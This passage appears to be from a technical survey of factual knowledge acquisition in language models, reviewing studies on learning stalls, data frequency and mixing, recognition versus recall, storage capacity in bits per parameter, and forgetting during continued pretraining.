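Attention patching does not explain why good attention patterns take so long to form. Zucchet and colleagues consider a statistical explanation and an optimisation explanation. The statistical explanation is that the model has not yet seen enough evidence. One biography of Ana Ruiz cannot show that her name determines her birth city, because the model needs repeated biographies to learn that the city stays the same. The optimisation explanation is that the model has seen enough evidence but learns from it slowly, because its parameters are near a saddle point, where the loss is almost flat although lower values exist. Zucchet and colleagues take the near-proportional growth of the stall as support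 for the statistical explanation.

Theoretical work weakens that inference. Nichani and colleagues' proof assumes that training follows the exact average loss over all facts, so their model never lacks evidence, and it still goes through the relation-only stage. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, reached a similar result with another simple model. It receives T random vectors of d numbers each, and the right output depends only on the last vector. The model has to learn both to attend to that vector and to transform it correctly. At the start its attention is uniform, so only a fraction 1/T of the useful signal gets through and the transformation improves slowly. While the transformation is poor, better attention brings almost no gain. Each eventually improves the other, and the loss drops suddenly. The time needed to leave the stall is approximately

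(√d · T / 2) · ln(ε · √d · T)

where ε is the fractional fall in loss that counts as leaving. Longer inputs and larger vectors both prolong the stall, even though this model also trains on the exact average error.

Repetition shortens the stall in the same model. If one particular vector fills the relevant position in a fraction p of the examples, the stall shrinks by a factor of about √(p²d + (1 − p)²), which is about four for d = 64 and p = ½. The model learns the transformation of the repeated vector early, which improves its attention and so speeds up learning for all other vectors. More frequent exposure can therefore end a stall sooner by making optimisation faster, without supplying missing evidence. The growth of the stall with the number of people is compatible with either missing evidence or slow optimisation, and optimisation alone is enough to produce a stall.

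The two Zucchet studies differ on the order of events. In the biography study, attention circuits form before the MLP layers store facts, while in the simple model the transformation starts to improve before attention does. Both could be true if weakly stored facts are enough to start training the attention patterns, which then allow the model to store the facts properly. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* supports this reading because it finds that partial knowledge builds up during the stall before accuracy improves.

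### Uneven exposure and warm-up

If attention patterns learned on some people also work for others, training often on a small group of people should be enough to end the stall. Zucchet and colleagues tested this on their biographies by making the probability of drawing the i-th person proportional to i^(−α). With α = 0 everyone appears equally often, and α = 1 gives the steep imbalance of Zipf's law. The stall was shortest with α between 0.6 and 0.8, regardless of population size. Steeper distributions lengthened it again, probably because the model overfitted to a handful of people.

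The imbalance that shortens the stall becomes a disadvantage later in training. With α = 0.7, 64,000 people and two million biographies, the most frequent person appears about 23,000 times, and the top 1,000 people take up about a quarter of all biographies. The least frequent person appears about 10 times, compared with 32 under equal frequency. After the stall, the average loss depends increasingly on rare people, whom the model learns most slowly, so equal frequency works best. The best degree of imbalance therefore depends on how much of the training time the stall would otherwise take up. Zucchet and colleagues found that this optimum increased with larger populations and shorter training.

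Changing the schedule during training avoids the compromise. In the warm-up used by Zucchet and colleagues, the model trains on a subset of people for a fixed time and then on everyone equally. With 128,000 people, the best warm-up run reached 94.92 per cent accuracy. To check that the gain did not come just from having fewer people to learn, they trained another model on 83,000 people throughout. It recalled 97.72 per cent of those people's attributes, but it was never trained on the other 45,000, so its accuracy over the full population would be 63.26 per cent. The warm-up settings they tried for this population probably did not include the best ones, so larger gains may be possible.

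These results partly explain why adding celebrities helped so much in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, since attention patterns formed on the celebrities would also work for everyone else. The effect may have been larger in their experiments because the other people had only one biography each.

Repetition can also teach a model to rely on frequency instead of finding the right answer. *The emergence of sparse attention* tests a model on looking up a value given earlier in its input. Repeating the relevant item within the input made the model learn this up to four times sooner, but too much repetition led it to pick the most frequent value instead of the right one. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) reports a related shortcut in models that learn to compare countries by area or GDP. When the frequencies of entities in the natural text followed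 Zipf's law, the models went through a strong early phase in which their answers tracked how often each country appeared. This phase was much weaker when the frequencies were equal. An imbalance that helps a model start recalling facts can therefore make it rely on frequency in a different task.

### Recognising a fact before recalling it

A model might recognise a correct statement without being able to supply the answer, and attribute accuracy would not detect this. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, tracked both abilities as models learned invented facts. They wrote 25 facts in each of six categories, such as medicine and politics, with ten paraphrases of each fact. They fine-tuned eight models from four families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on the paraphrases alone. After every epoch, they tested whether each model could supply the answer, such as the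 cure for a fictional disease, and whether it could judge a statement with the right answer as true and one with a wrong answer as false. They averaged accuracy on the two judgements, so a model that always says yes scores 50 per cent.

Recognition came before recall in every model. For part of training, recognition could be well above chance while recall was still near zero. This gap usually closed with more training, and faster in larger models, but the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4 Mini still had a gap at the end. The training loss fell smoothly while the gap opened and closed, so the loss curve does not show when either ability emerges.

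One likely reason is that recognition requires less information than recall. Suppose a model has learned 3 bits about which of 300 universities Ana Ruiz attended. It gives the right one a probability of 8/300, or 2.7 per cent. This is eight times chance, but may be too low for the model to name the university. To answer a yes-or-no question, the model only needs enough information to tell the right university from a wrong one. Davidson and colleagues give a similar explanation, that judging an answer is a choice between two options, while producing an answer means selecting a whole sequence of tokens. Their experiment does not test this directly.

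Davidson and colleagues found the same pattern for real facts in OpenAI's GPT 5.4. For basketball games from around 2013, the model gave the right score 50 per cent of the time, accepted 80 per cent of correct scores and rejected 88 per cent of wrong ones. The gap between recognition and recall tended to be smaller for facts with more coverage on the web. This supports the idea that recall needs more exposure than recognition, although the researchers could not see what GPT 5.4 was trained on.

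Changing a fact also affects the two abilities differently. After further training on sentences that gave a new answer without saying the old one was now false, the models produced the new answer but still accepted the old one as well. A test of recall alone would suggest that the new fact had replaced the old one.

Because Davidson and colleagues fine-tuned finished models, their results do not show whether recognition also appears first in a model trained from scratch. Zucchet and colleagues measured only how well models predict attributes, so during the stall a model might already recognise some facts that it cannot produce. Any such recognition is probably limited, because the loss stays at the baseline, and a model that gave right answers noticeably more probability than wrong ones would normally have a lower loss.

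### Making rote-learned facts usable

Fine-tuning did little to help Allen-Zhu and Li's models recall facts they had learned in only one wording. Wu, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, report a case in which later training does help. They generated 100 fictional subject-object pairs for each of five relations, such as mother and author. In the rote phase, a pretrained model saw each pair only as the subject, then a meaningless token that stood for the relation, then the object. For the relation "mother", it might read "Gene Finley", the token, and "Cody Ross". They then fine-tuned the model on ordinary questions about some of the pairs, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?", and tested it on other pairs and other wordings.

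After 20 epochs of rote training, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 36 per cent of the test prompts correctly. One epoch of fine-tuning on 50 pairs per relation, with a single question wording, raised this to 76 per cent. With ten wordings, it reached 91 per cent. Seven other models of 1 to 14 billion parameters also improved substantially. However, this measure is lenient because the right answer can appear anywhere in the next 50 tokens. The average probability of the right answer immediately after an unfamiliar wording rose only from 0 to 0.17.

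More rote training made the second phase more effective. The table gives results for the author relation on wordings outside the fine-tuning data.

| Epochs of rote training | Rote recall after this phase | Pairs in fine-tuning | Epochs of fine-tuning | Accuracy, new wordings | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48% | 50 | 1 | 35% | 0.08 |
| 6 | 100% | 50 | 1 | 89% | 0.41 |
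| 10 | 100% | 50 | 1 | 98% | 0.62 |
| 20 | 100% | 50 | 1 | 98% | 0.69 |
| 20 | 100% | 1 | 8 | 76% | 0.36 |

Rote recall was perfect after 6 epochs, but training to 20 epochs raised the later probability of the right answer from 0.41 to 0.69. Perfect recall in the training format therefore does not show how firmly a model has stored a fact. A single pair was also enough for the model to answer ordinary questions about many of the other 99.

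Wu and colleagues conclude that the second phase gives the meaningless token a meaning and leaves the stored pairs largely unchanged. The network's internal vectors for the token moved closer to those for questions about the right relation, but not to those for unrelated questions. The second phase failed when the rote phase used only subjects and objects, without the token. In another test, Wu and colleagues took a model that had memorised 100 mother–child pairs and fine-tuned it to say, for 50 of them, that the mother was abusing the child. The model extended the claim to the other pairs and still answered the original question correctly.

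Two differences may explain why this worked when Allen-Zhu and Li's fine-tuning did not. In the rote phase, the model has to rely on the name, because only the token separates the name from the object, whereas a fixed biography offers other clues. Wu and colleagues also started from pretrained models, which already had mechanisms for recalling facts and could interpret questions about mothers and authors. Neither study varies these two conditions separately. The studies also differ in scale, since Wu and colleagues used 100 pairs per relation and Allen-Zhu and Li used 100,000 people.

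The gains were smaller when an answer required more than direct recall. After training on some reversed examples, Qwen2.5-1.5B correctly answered 26 per cent of reversed questions about other mother–child pairs, compared with 1 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. For questions that combine two facts, such as where a person's child studied, accuracy was 14 per cent both without rote training on the first relation and after 15 epochs of it. It rose to 36 per cent after 20 epochs, but accuracy on a multiple-choice version of the same questions stayed at 16 per cent. With both facts in the prompt, the model answered 95 per cent correctly, so it struggled mainly to retrieve and combine facts from its parameters.

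## How many facts can a model store?

Zucchet and colleagues trained models that could store far more facts than they were given. In their standard run, the facts about all 64,000 people come to about 3.8 million bits, or less than 0.1 bits for each of the model's 44 million parameters. To find a model's capacity, the most information it can store, researchers have to keep adding facts until the model can store no more.

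### Counting bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li did this in 2024 with the bioS biographies. They count the bits in the facts, subtract what the model still gets wrong, and divide by the number of parameters:

R = N · [log₂(N₀ / e^p₁) + log₂(S₀ / e^p₂)] / P

N is the number of people and P is the number of parameters. N₀ is the number of possible names (160 million), and S₀ is the number of possible combinations of attributes. The model's average surprisal is p₁ for a person's name and p₂ for all of that person's attributes together, both in nats. Each logarithm is a baseline minus a surprisal, so the formula adds up the bits the model has learned.

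The attributes of one bioS person contain log₂ S₀ = 47.6 bits. Five independent attributes account for 46.6 bits, and the choice between two pronouns adds 1 bit. The attributes of 100,000 people therefore contain 4.76 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, a model needs about 2.4 million parameters to store them.

Names add to this. Picking one name out of 160 million takes 27.3 bits. A model that has learned exactly which 100,000 names occur still can't predict whose biography comes next, so its average surprisal can't fall below log₂ 100,000 = 16.6 bits. It has therefore learned the difference, 10.6 bits per person, about names. With names included, the facts about the population total 5.8 million bits and take 2.9 million parameters to store.

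The same calculation works for a model that has learned only some of the facts. Suppose a model with 2 million parameters has learned the names perfectly but has a surprisal of 18 bits on each person's attributes. It has stored 10.6 + 47.6 − 18 = 40.2 bits per person. This is about 4 million bits in total, or 2 bits per parameter.

A single ratio doesn't measure capacity, because the data may contain too few facts to fill the model. For example, a model with 100 million parameters trained on these 100,000 people can't score above 0.06, even if it learns every fact. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore trained models of 1 million to 500 million parameters on populations of 10,000 to 10 million people, and looked for the highest ratio across all combinations. They also proved that a model with a given loss must store at least approximately the number of bits given by the formula, provided the facts are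 drawn at random. The proof needs this condition because a programmer who knew the facts in advance could write them into the model's architecture, and the model would then need no parameters to store them.

### About 2 bits, after 1,000 exposures

When the models saw each person 1,000 times, the peak was slightly above 2 bits per parameter regardless of the network's depth or width, and no model exceeded 2.3. Models that needed to store at most 1.8 bits per parameter learned nearly everything, so 3.2 million parameters should be enough for the 100,000 people and their names. The parameter count leaves out embeddings for tokens that never occur in the biographies, which reduces GPT-2 small from 124 million parameters to 88 million. If all its parameters were counted, the same model would store about 1.4 bits per parameter.

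With 100 exposures, the peak fell to about 1 bit per parameter. Storing the same facts about the 100,000 people would then take about twice as many parameters. Differences in architecture also mattered more with fewer exposures. The table gives approximate peaks, some calculated from the ratios that Allen-Zhu and Li report.

| Model | Bits per parameter, 1,000 exposures | Bits per parameter, 100 exposures |
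|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design | 2 | 1 |
| Llama design | 2 | 0.8 |
| GPT-2 design without MLP layers | 2 | under 0.7 |
| GPT-2 design with 32 experts per layer | 1.5 | 0.7 |

The weaker result for Llama comes from its gated MLP layers, which multiply two transformed copies of the vector together and are harder to train. Models without MLP layers needed more exposures but eventually stored as much per parameter as the others, so attention layers can hold facts too. The model in the last row has 32 smaller networks, or experts, in each MLP layer and uses only a few of them for each token. It used 8.8 per cent of its parameters at a time but still stored about three-quarters as much per parameter as an ordinary model.

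Allen-Zhu and Li also rounded the trained parameters from 16 bits to 8, and the models lost almost no knowledge. The models therefore stored about a quarter of what 8-bit numbers could hold in principle. Rounding to 4 bits reduced capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter, though training at 4 bits from the start might give a higher capacity.

Bits per parameter measure what a model can predict in the wording of its training text. Models trained on varied biographies could also use most of this knowledge to answer questions after fine-tuning, although accuracy fell by a factor of about 1.2 for models at the limit of their capacity. But models trained on a single fixed biography per person also stored nearly 2 bits per parameter, and Allen-Zhu and Li's earlier work had found that such models can use almost none of this knowledge to answer questions. A model with a high capacity figure has therefore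 memorised its training data, but may not be able to recall the facts in other wordings.

Allen-Zhu and Li infer that a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits of knowledge, more than English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks contain combined. They estimate that these sources total 20.5 billion words but did not measure the knowledge in them. The comparison assumes less than 0.7 bits of knowledge per word, and the model would need to see every fact around 1,000 times.

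### Why random sequences give a higher figure

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues measured a capacity of 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025). They trained small models with GPT-2's architecture on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token therefore carries 11 bits, and each sequence carries 704. Since no sequence helps to predict another, a model can only reduce a sequence's surprisal below 704 bits by memorising it. The researchers added up these reductions over the dataset, repeated the measurement with increasingly large datasets, and took the highest total as the model's capacity.

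A model with 6.9 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to 35,700 complete sequences. Across 16 combinations of depth and width, the estimates ranged from 2.9 to 3.9 bits per parameter and averaged 3.51. Doubling the numerical precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only to 3.83, so most of the added bits stored no extra data.

Quantisation, the rounding of parameters to fewer bits, cannot explain the gap, because Allen-Zhu and Li measured the 2-bit figure on models trained with 16-bit numbers. They rounded the parameters only afterwards, and rounding to 8 bits had almost no effect. Morris and colleagues, however, describe the figure as an estimate made through quantisation.

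The two studies count every token in a random sequence but only the name and attributes in a biography. With biographies, the model also has to learn the sentence patterns and how to connect each attribute with the name in many different wordings. The 2 bits exclude any capacity used for this. Morris and colleagues test verbatim memorisation, since the model only has to continue a sequence it has seen in exactly that form.

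Their models also saw the training data many more times. Training lasted a million steps of 2,048 sequences each, so each sequence in a dataset just large enough to fill the model above would appear more than 50,000 times. When one model was trained on 8 million sequences, with about 256 exposures to each, it stored little more than half as much as it did from smaller datasets. Morris and colleagues expect that it would have stored as much with longer training. Neither study varies exposures, type of content and model size separately, so we don't know how much each contributes to the gap. The 2-bit figure is more relevant for facts that a model should recall in new wordings, while 3.5 bits is better read as an estimate of raw storage.

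Morris and colleagues also trained models on ordinary web text, where learning general patterns helps a model predict passages it has never seen. Models trained on small datasets memorised individual passages. Once a dataset contained more information than a model could hold, the model memorised less about each passage and began to predict unseen text better. A model therefore has to divide its capacity between facts and everything else it could learn from its training data.

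### Facts among other text

Allen-Zhu and Li created such competition by filling seven-eighths of the training tokens with junk biographies from a separate population of 100 million people. Each of these people appeared less than once on average, so the model could learn almost nothing about them. With 100 exposures to each person in the useful data, the model stored about 20 times less useful knowledge than it did without the junk. More exposures made up most of the loss. Compared with the junk-free run at 100 exposures, capacity was 3 times lower at 300 exposures and 1.3 times lower at 1,000.

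Capacity for the useful facts stayed the same when the other seven-eighths of the training data was repetitive junk, describing only 1,000 people over and over. Putting a special token at the start of each useful biography reduced the loss of capacity at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. Allen-Zhu and Li compare the token to a web address such as wikipedia.org at the top of a page, from which a model could learn that a source is worth memorising.

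Unlike junk, real web text is useful for a model to learn. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed synthetic biographies with a large collection of educational web pages. They trained Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters and varied the share r of training tokens that came from biographies. Each invented person has five attributes, and a program picks one of five templates for each attribute whenever it writes a biography. They count a fact as learned if the model's most probable continuation of a template exactly matches the attribute.

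They first held the share fixed and varied the size of the model. With 320,000 people and 32 billion training tokens, small models recalled almost nothing, and beyond a certain size accuracy quickly rose above 60 per cent. The smaller the share of biographies, the larger the model had to be. Varying the share at a fixed size gave similar thresholds:

| Model | People | Accuracy near zero | Facts learned |
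|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 320,000 | share of 0.1 to 0.25 | improves steadily above 0.3 |
| 410 million parameters | 1.28 million | share of 0.1 to 0.3 | 80% at a share of 0.4 |

Limited capacity does not explain these failures. If each person's attributes carry about as many bits as in bioS, storing the attributes of 320,000 people takes about 15 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, the 70-million-parameter model could hold 140 million bits.

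Longer training did not help much either. At a share of 0.2, Gu and colleagues trained the 70-million-parameter model 16 times as long and the larger one 4 times as long. Accuracy stayed near zero, even though each biography had appeared hundreds or even thousands of times. Between shares of 0.8 and 0.4, halving the share roughly doubled the training needed to reach a given accuracy, as expected if only the number of exposures mattered. Below 0.4, the training needed grew much faster as the share fell. At 0.25, the smaller model needed more than twice as many steps as predicted by an exponential curve fitted to the higher shares.

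### How a threshold can arise

Gu and colleagues explain the thresholds by how a model with limited capacity can best reduce its total loss. Suppose the model can store M bits, and each fact makes up a fraction p of the factual text. Storing one more bit about a fact lowers the average loss by r · p, because the bit is useful only when that fact comes up. This gain is the same for all equally frequent facts.

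The gain from web text is not constant. The most widely useful patterns, such as common words and grammar, reduce the loss a great deal, and each further bit brings less. Loss on web text typically follows a power law, C + A · M^(−α), where C, A and α are constants. The gain from one more bit is then

(1 − r) · A · α · M^(−α−1)

A model that allocates its capacity optimally uses all of it for web text until this gain falls to r · p. Facts then offer the larger gain, so all further capacity goes to them until the model has learned them all. If a model is too small for the gain from web text to fall that far, it learns none of the facts, even though it has enough capacity to store them. Accuracy rises steeply above the threshold because all the facts become worth learning at the same model size.

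When facts make up only a small share of the training text, the minimum frequency a fact needs to be learned by a model of size M, counted over all the text, is approximately proportional to 1 / M^(α+1). Gu and colleagues tested this by dividing 10,000 people into 100 groups that appeared at different frequencies and finding the group at which accuracy dropped below 80 per cent. The threshold frequency fell with model size with an exponent of 1.15, compared with the 1.28 predicted from the loss on web text (α = 0.283). At the measured exponent, a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer.

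They found a similar pattern for real facts. They asked models questions about Wikidata entities and used monthly views of the entities' Wikipedia articles as a stand-in for frequency. Within the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, larger models generally reached 60 per cent accuracy on less popular subjects than smaller models did. The slope of this relationship differed between families, and page views are only a rough measure of how often a fact appears in training text.

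The theory describes a model that has finished learning and uses its capacity perfectly. Actual runs stop earlier, and if accuracy on some facts is still near zero at that point, we can't tell whether those facts are not worth learning or the model is learning them extremely slowly. Gu and colleagues also found thresholds in models of 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, but trained these on only 1 to 2 billion tokens, far too few to test a theory about models that have finished learning. They mention earlier work that suggests a different cause, in which a model forgets a rare fact between exposures, which would also produce a minimum frequency.

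Allen-Zhu and Li's results with junk data fit the allocation theory fairly well. Biographies of people who appear less than once on average slow the model's learning but offer almost nothing to learn, so they don't compete for capacity in the long run. This could be why extra exposures recovered most of the loss in their experiment but hardly helped in Gu and colleagues' runs at low shares. No experiment has compared the two kinds of filler text directly.

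### Choosing a mix for continued pretraining

If there is a minimum frequency, a developer who adds new documents to continued pretraining has to consider how often each fact appears per million tokens of the whole mix, as well as its total number of exposures. A hundred exposures may be enough to teach a fact in a short run but not when spread through a much longer one. In Gu and colleagues' tests with different batch sizes, frequency per token predicted learning better than frequency per training step.

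Raising the share of new documents in the training mix makes their facts more frequent, but leaves less training for general text. Gu and colleagues tested two other ways to make the facts more frequent. They continued training a 410-million-parameter Pythia model on a mix of its original training data and Wikipedia biographies of 275,000 real people, then asked it for each person's birth year and month. They stopped a run if its loss on the original data rose by 0.05, which corresponded to a drop of about 2 per cent on general tests. The model learned slowly when biographies made up 0.1 or 0.15 of the mix. At 0.2, the run reached the stopping point after 20 billion tokens, when the model had learned few facts.

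One remedy was to remove half of the biographies. At a share of 0.1, each remaining person appeared twice as often, and the model learned four times as many facts. The other was to add short entries with only a name, birth date and occupation, which repeat a fact in far fewer tokens than a paragraph. With the overall share still at 0.1, the model learned about four times as many facts when these entries were 10 per cent of the size of the original biographies, and about 20 times as many when they were 30 per cent.

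The limit can be abrupt, as Gu and colleagues showed with a model trained from scratch. They removed different proportions of 1.28 million synthetic people from the training data. The accuracy figures appear to cover all 1.28 million, including the people removed.

| People kept in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 25% | 23.5% |
| 50% | 37.5% |
| 56.25% | 39.8% |
| 62.5% | near zero |

The model learned nearly everything it was given when the data included a quarter of the people. With slightly more than half, it missed a larger proportion but learned about more people in total. Adding a few more then made each person in the data appear so rarely that the model learned about almost none of them.

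Small trial runs are therefore a poor guide to choosing a data mix. A set of documents might look useless in a trial on a 70-million-parameter model even though a larger model would learn it well from the same mix. But the exact thresholds from these experiments don't carry over to other models. Gu and colleagues measured them mainly in models trained from scratch, on uniform facts that all reach the threshold together. Facts in real documents vary in frequency and difficulty, so their learning curve should be smoother. A pretrained model also starts with much of its capacity already in use, which the theory doesn't account for.

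### Building a memory by hand

Capacity measurements show how much a network stores, but not how its parameters can hold so many facts. To study this, some researchers calculate the weights of an MLP directly from a list of facts, without training. They treat each fact as a pair of vectors, a key for the subject and relation and a value for the answer. The MLP stores the fact if its output for the key scores higher with the right value than with any other. For K keys and V possible values, there are K · log₂ V bits to store, so the number of parameters must grow at least in proportion to K · log V.

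*Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) reached this rate by compressing the answers. Storing a full output vector of d numbers for each of the K keys would take about d · K parameters. Instead, an encoder gives each key a code of about log V numbers, and a linear decoder expands the code into a full vector. A random projection to so few dimensions usually preserves which value scores highest, so the expanded vector still gives the right answer. This works best when the value vectors are well separated. The earlier construction by Nichani and colleagues had a proven requirement of K · log¹² V parameters, which grows much faster.

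Dugan and colleagues' construction needed about 20 times as many parameters as MLPs trained in the usual way to store the same facts. This fell to about 4 times as many when they kept the two-part design but trained the encoder and decoder. The construction shows that an MLP's capacity for facts can grow at the best possible rate, but it does not yield the figure of 2 bits per parameter or prove that trained networks use the same method.

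An MLP inside a transformer faces a further difficulty, because attention delivers the key mixed with traces of the surrounding words. Dugan and colleagues found a trade-off: the more facts they packed into an MLP of a given size, the less reliably a transformer could use them. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, analysed this through the margin, the difference between the score of the right value and that of its closest competitor. In their construction, every fact adds its own term to the MLP's output matrix. A key activates its own term strongly and the others weakly, and this unwanted activation, or cross-talk, reduces the margin. When the keys and values point evenly in all directions,

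smallest margin ≥ 1 − C · √(F · log F / (m · d))

where F is the number of facts, m the width of the MLP's hidden layer, d the length of the vectors and C a constant. Since the number of parameters is proportional to m · d, the number of facts can grow almost as fast as the number of parameters before cross-talk cancels the signal.

Any margin above zero is enough to store the facts if the keys are exact. But when Garcia and colleagues put a trained MLP into a transformer, recall became reliable only after the margin was well above zero. A model filled close to its limit might therefore lose facts through small disturbances, perhaps including parameter changes in later training, but neither study tests that. The two studies share most of their authors, so they don't confirm each other independently. Allen-Zhu and Li's models without MLP layers stored just as much after 1,000 exposures, so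 an efficient MLP memory can only be part of the explanation.

### Estimating a model's size from what it knows

If larger models store more facts, the facts a model can recall should indicate its size. Gu and colleagues used their relation between a model's size and the popularity of the facts it can recall to estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4 has 514 billion parameters, with a 95 per cent interval from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion.

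*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates a model's size from its accuracy on 1,400 factual questions. The questions span seven levels of obscurity, and the most obscure cover the founding years of little-known institutions and the specialities of rarely cited computer scientists. Li tested 93 open models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and fitted a line relating accuracy to the logarithm of size. To check the line, Li left out each model in turn and estimated its size from a line fitted to the others. The estimate was within a factor of 2 of the true size for 72 per cent of models and within a factor of 3 for 86 per cent. A closed model estimated at 1 trillion parameters could therefore plausibly have anywhere from about 330 billion to 3 trillion.

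The method assumes that a model has to store the answers and can't work them out. If better training methods let models fit more of these facts into the same number of parameters, newer models should score higher than older ones of equal size. Li found no clear trend among 100 open models with known release dates. Accuracy rose by 0.0013 a month, with an interval that includes zero. The recent pace of improvement on general benchmarks would imply a rise of 0.0129 a month.

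For models divided into experts, the total number of parameters predicted factual accuracy better than the number active for each token, explaining 67 per cent of the variation compared with 41 per cent. Allen-Zhu and Li's controlled experiment with 32 experts supports the same conclusion.

The assumption that a model will answer whenever it has stored the fact is less reliable. Li reports that refusals can lower the score of a heavily safety-trained model by tens of percentage points, and treats the estimates for such models as lower bounds.

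Training data may be a larger problem. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, the same network stored half as much after 100 exposures to each fact as after 1,000, and far less when the training data also contained junk. Two models of equal size can therefore recall different numbers of rare facts if their training data differ. The spread among the 93 open models includes some of this variation, but a closed model with unusual data could fall outside that spread.

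The theoretical link to capacity is also weaker than it appears. Li estimates that a founding year takes about 9 bits to store, so all 1,400 answers would take 12,600 bits, or some 6,300 parameters at 2 bits per parameter. Any estimate in the billions of parameters depends on the questions being a representative sample of everything the model knows, and on the fitted line holding for closed models. Li also dropped questions that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right. This removes ambiguous questions, but it also favours questions on which accuracy rises with capability, so the fit may look closer than it would without this filter.

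## What decides whether a new fact is learned in continued pretraining?

A model with plenty of spare capacity can still fail to learn a new fact. In continued pretraining, whether it learns the fact also depends on how long it had already trained, the learning rate (which sets the size of each parameter update), and how the new text presents the fact. Studies seem to disagree about timing. One found that late checkpoints learn new facts about as well as early ones, another found that late checkpoints learn them less well, and a third found that learning gets easier as training goes on.

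### What each exposure adds, and how the gain fades

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed the pretraining of OLMo, an open model with published checkpoints and the exact order of its training data. They used versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, starting from checkpoints trained on about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. They continued training on the original data but inserted passages about invented entities, such as a government of Mars, every 100 steps. GPT-4 wrote the 120 passages. The model saw 40 of them ten times in identical words, 40 in ten different wordings, and 40 only once.

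Each passage has 15 test sentences that end in a phrase the model has to predict. Five come directly from the passage, five paraphrase those sentences, and five require the model to combine information from several sentences. After every training step, Chang and colleagues recorded the log probability of the final phrase, which is its surprisal with the sign reversed. One exposure takes several steps to have its full effect, because the training program carries part of each update over into the following ones. Their measure of the immediate gain, effectivity, therefore uses the highest value within 50 steps:

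effectivity = peak log probability − log probability just before the exposure

A second measure, retainability, is the share of the total gain that remains t steps after the last peak. Suppose the surprisal of an answer falls from 10 bits before the first exposure to 6 bits at the last peak, then rises to 7 bits t steps later. Three of the four bits gained remain, so retainability is 0.75.

Every exposure produced a jump in log probability followed by a decline, and the model learned a fact by accumulating what was left of each jump. Retainability R fell by about the same amount whenever the number of steps grew tenfold:

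R(t₂) ≈ R(t₁) − a · log₁₀(t₂ / t₁)

For the middle 7B checkpoint and identical passages, a was 0.25, so the model lost about a quarter of its gain between steps 10 and 100, and another quarter between steps 100 and 1,000. Chang and colleagues call this a power law, because when log probability falls in proportion to log t, probability falls as a power of t. Identical passages gave larger immediate gains than reworded ones, even on the paraphrased test sentences, but these gains usually faded faster. By the end of the measurements, both kinds of passage had led to similar improvements.

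If the decline continues along the same line, the whole gain eventually disappears. For reworded passages and paraphrased tests, the middle 7B checkpoint would lose it after about 87 billion tokens, or 21,000 steps. Chang and colleagues infer that a model can't learn a fact that appears less than once in that interval, however long it trains. But they followed the decline for only about 1,500 steps, so the estimate extrapolates to more than ten times the period they measured.

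With batches one-sixteenth of the size, the same estimate drops to about 2.5 billion tokens, mostly because each step covers fewer tokens. The interval shrinks only by about half when counted in steps.

The immediate gain was no larger at later checkpoints. The original training schedule had lowered the 7B model's learning rate from 0.00028 at the early checkpoint to 0.0001 at the late one, which could have hidden an improvement. Chang and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the same constant learning rate for all three checkpoints, and again found no improvement. The 7B model did gain more per exposure than the 1B model at the same learning rate. Chang and colleagues conclude that longer pretraining improves a model's knowledge because the model encounters more facts more often, not because it becomes better at learning them.

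### Knowledge entropy

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, reached a less favourable conclusion about late checkpoints. They treat each row of an MLP layer's second matrix as a memory vector v, with a coefficient c that the first matrix determines:

MLP output = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₘvₘ

Knowledge entropy measures how evenly a model draws on these vectors. Kim and colleagues average the absolute size of each coefficient over all tokens in a sample of text. They divide each average by the total for the layer, which gives shares pᵢ that add up to 1, then compute the entropy of the shares and add up the layers:

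knowledge entropy = Σ over layers (−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

In a layer with four memory vectors and equal average coefficients, the entropy is 2 bits. If the averages are 5, 1, 1 and 1, it is 1.55 bits. This entropy describes which parts of the memory are active, not how uncertain the model is about an answer.

The coefficients also affect learning, because the update to each memory vector is proportional to its coefficient. In the second example, the vector with the largest coefficient receives updates five times as large as those to the other vectors. Kim and colleagues argue that when knowledge entropy is low, training on new facts repeatedly overwrites the same few vectors.

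To test this, they trained OLMo checkpoints on about 210 million tokens of medical abstracts from PubMed, mixed with an expanded set of Chang and colleagues' fictional passages. The model saw 70 passages in ten wordings each and 60 passages only once. Acquisition is the percentage drop in average surprisal on the test phrases from the start to the end of the run. The table gives the results for the 1B model.

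| Learning rate in the new training | After 118,000 pretraining steps | After 369,000 | After 554,000 | After 738,000 (final) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 21.6% | 23.0% | 23.7% | 22.6% |
| 0.0004 (main setting) | 25.2% | 24.8% | 21.4% | 18.8% |
| 0.001 | 17.3% | 15.7% | 10.7% | 5.0% |

Knowledge entropy also fell steadily during pretraining, and its correlation with acquisition was 0.94 in the main setting. This is weak evidence of a causal link, because anything that declines throughout pretraining would show a similar correlation. The entropy of attention weights and of next-token predictions declined too.

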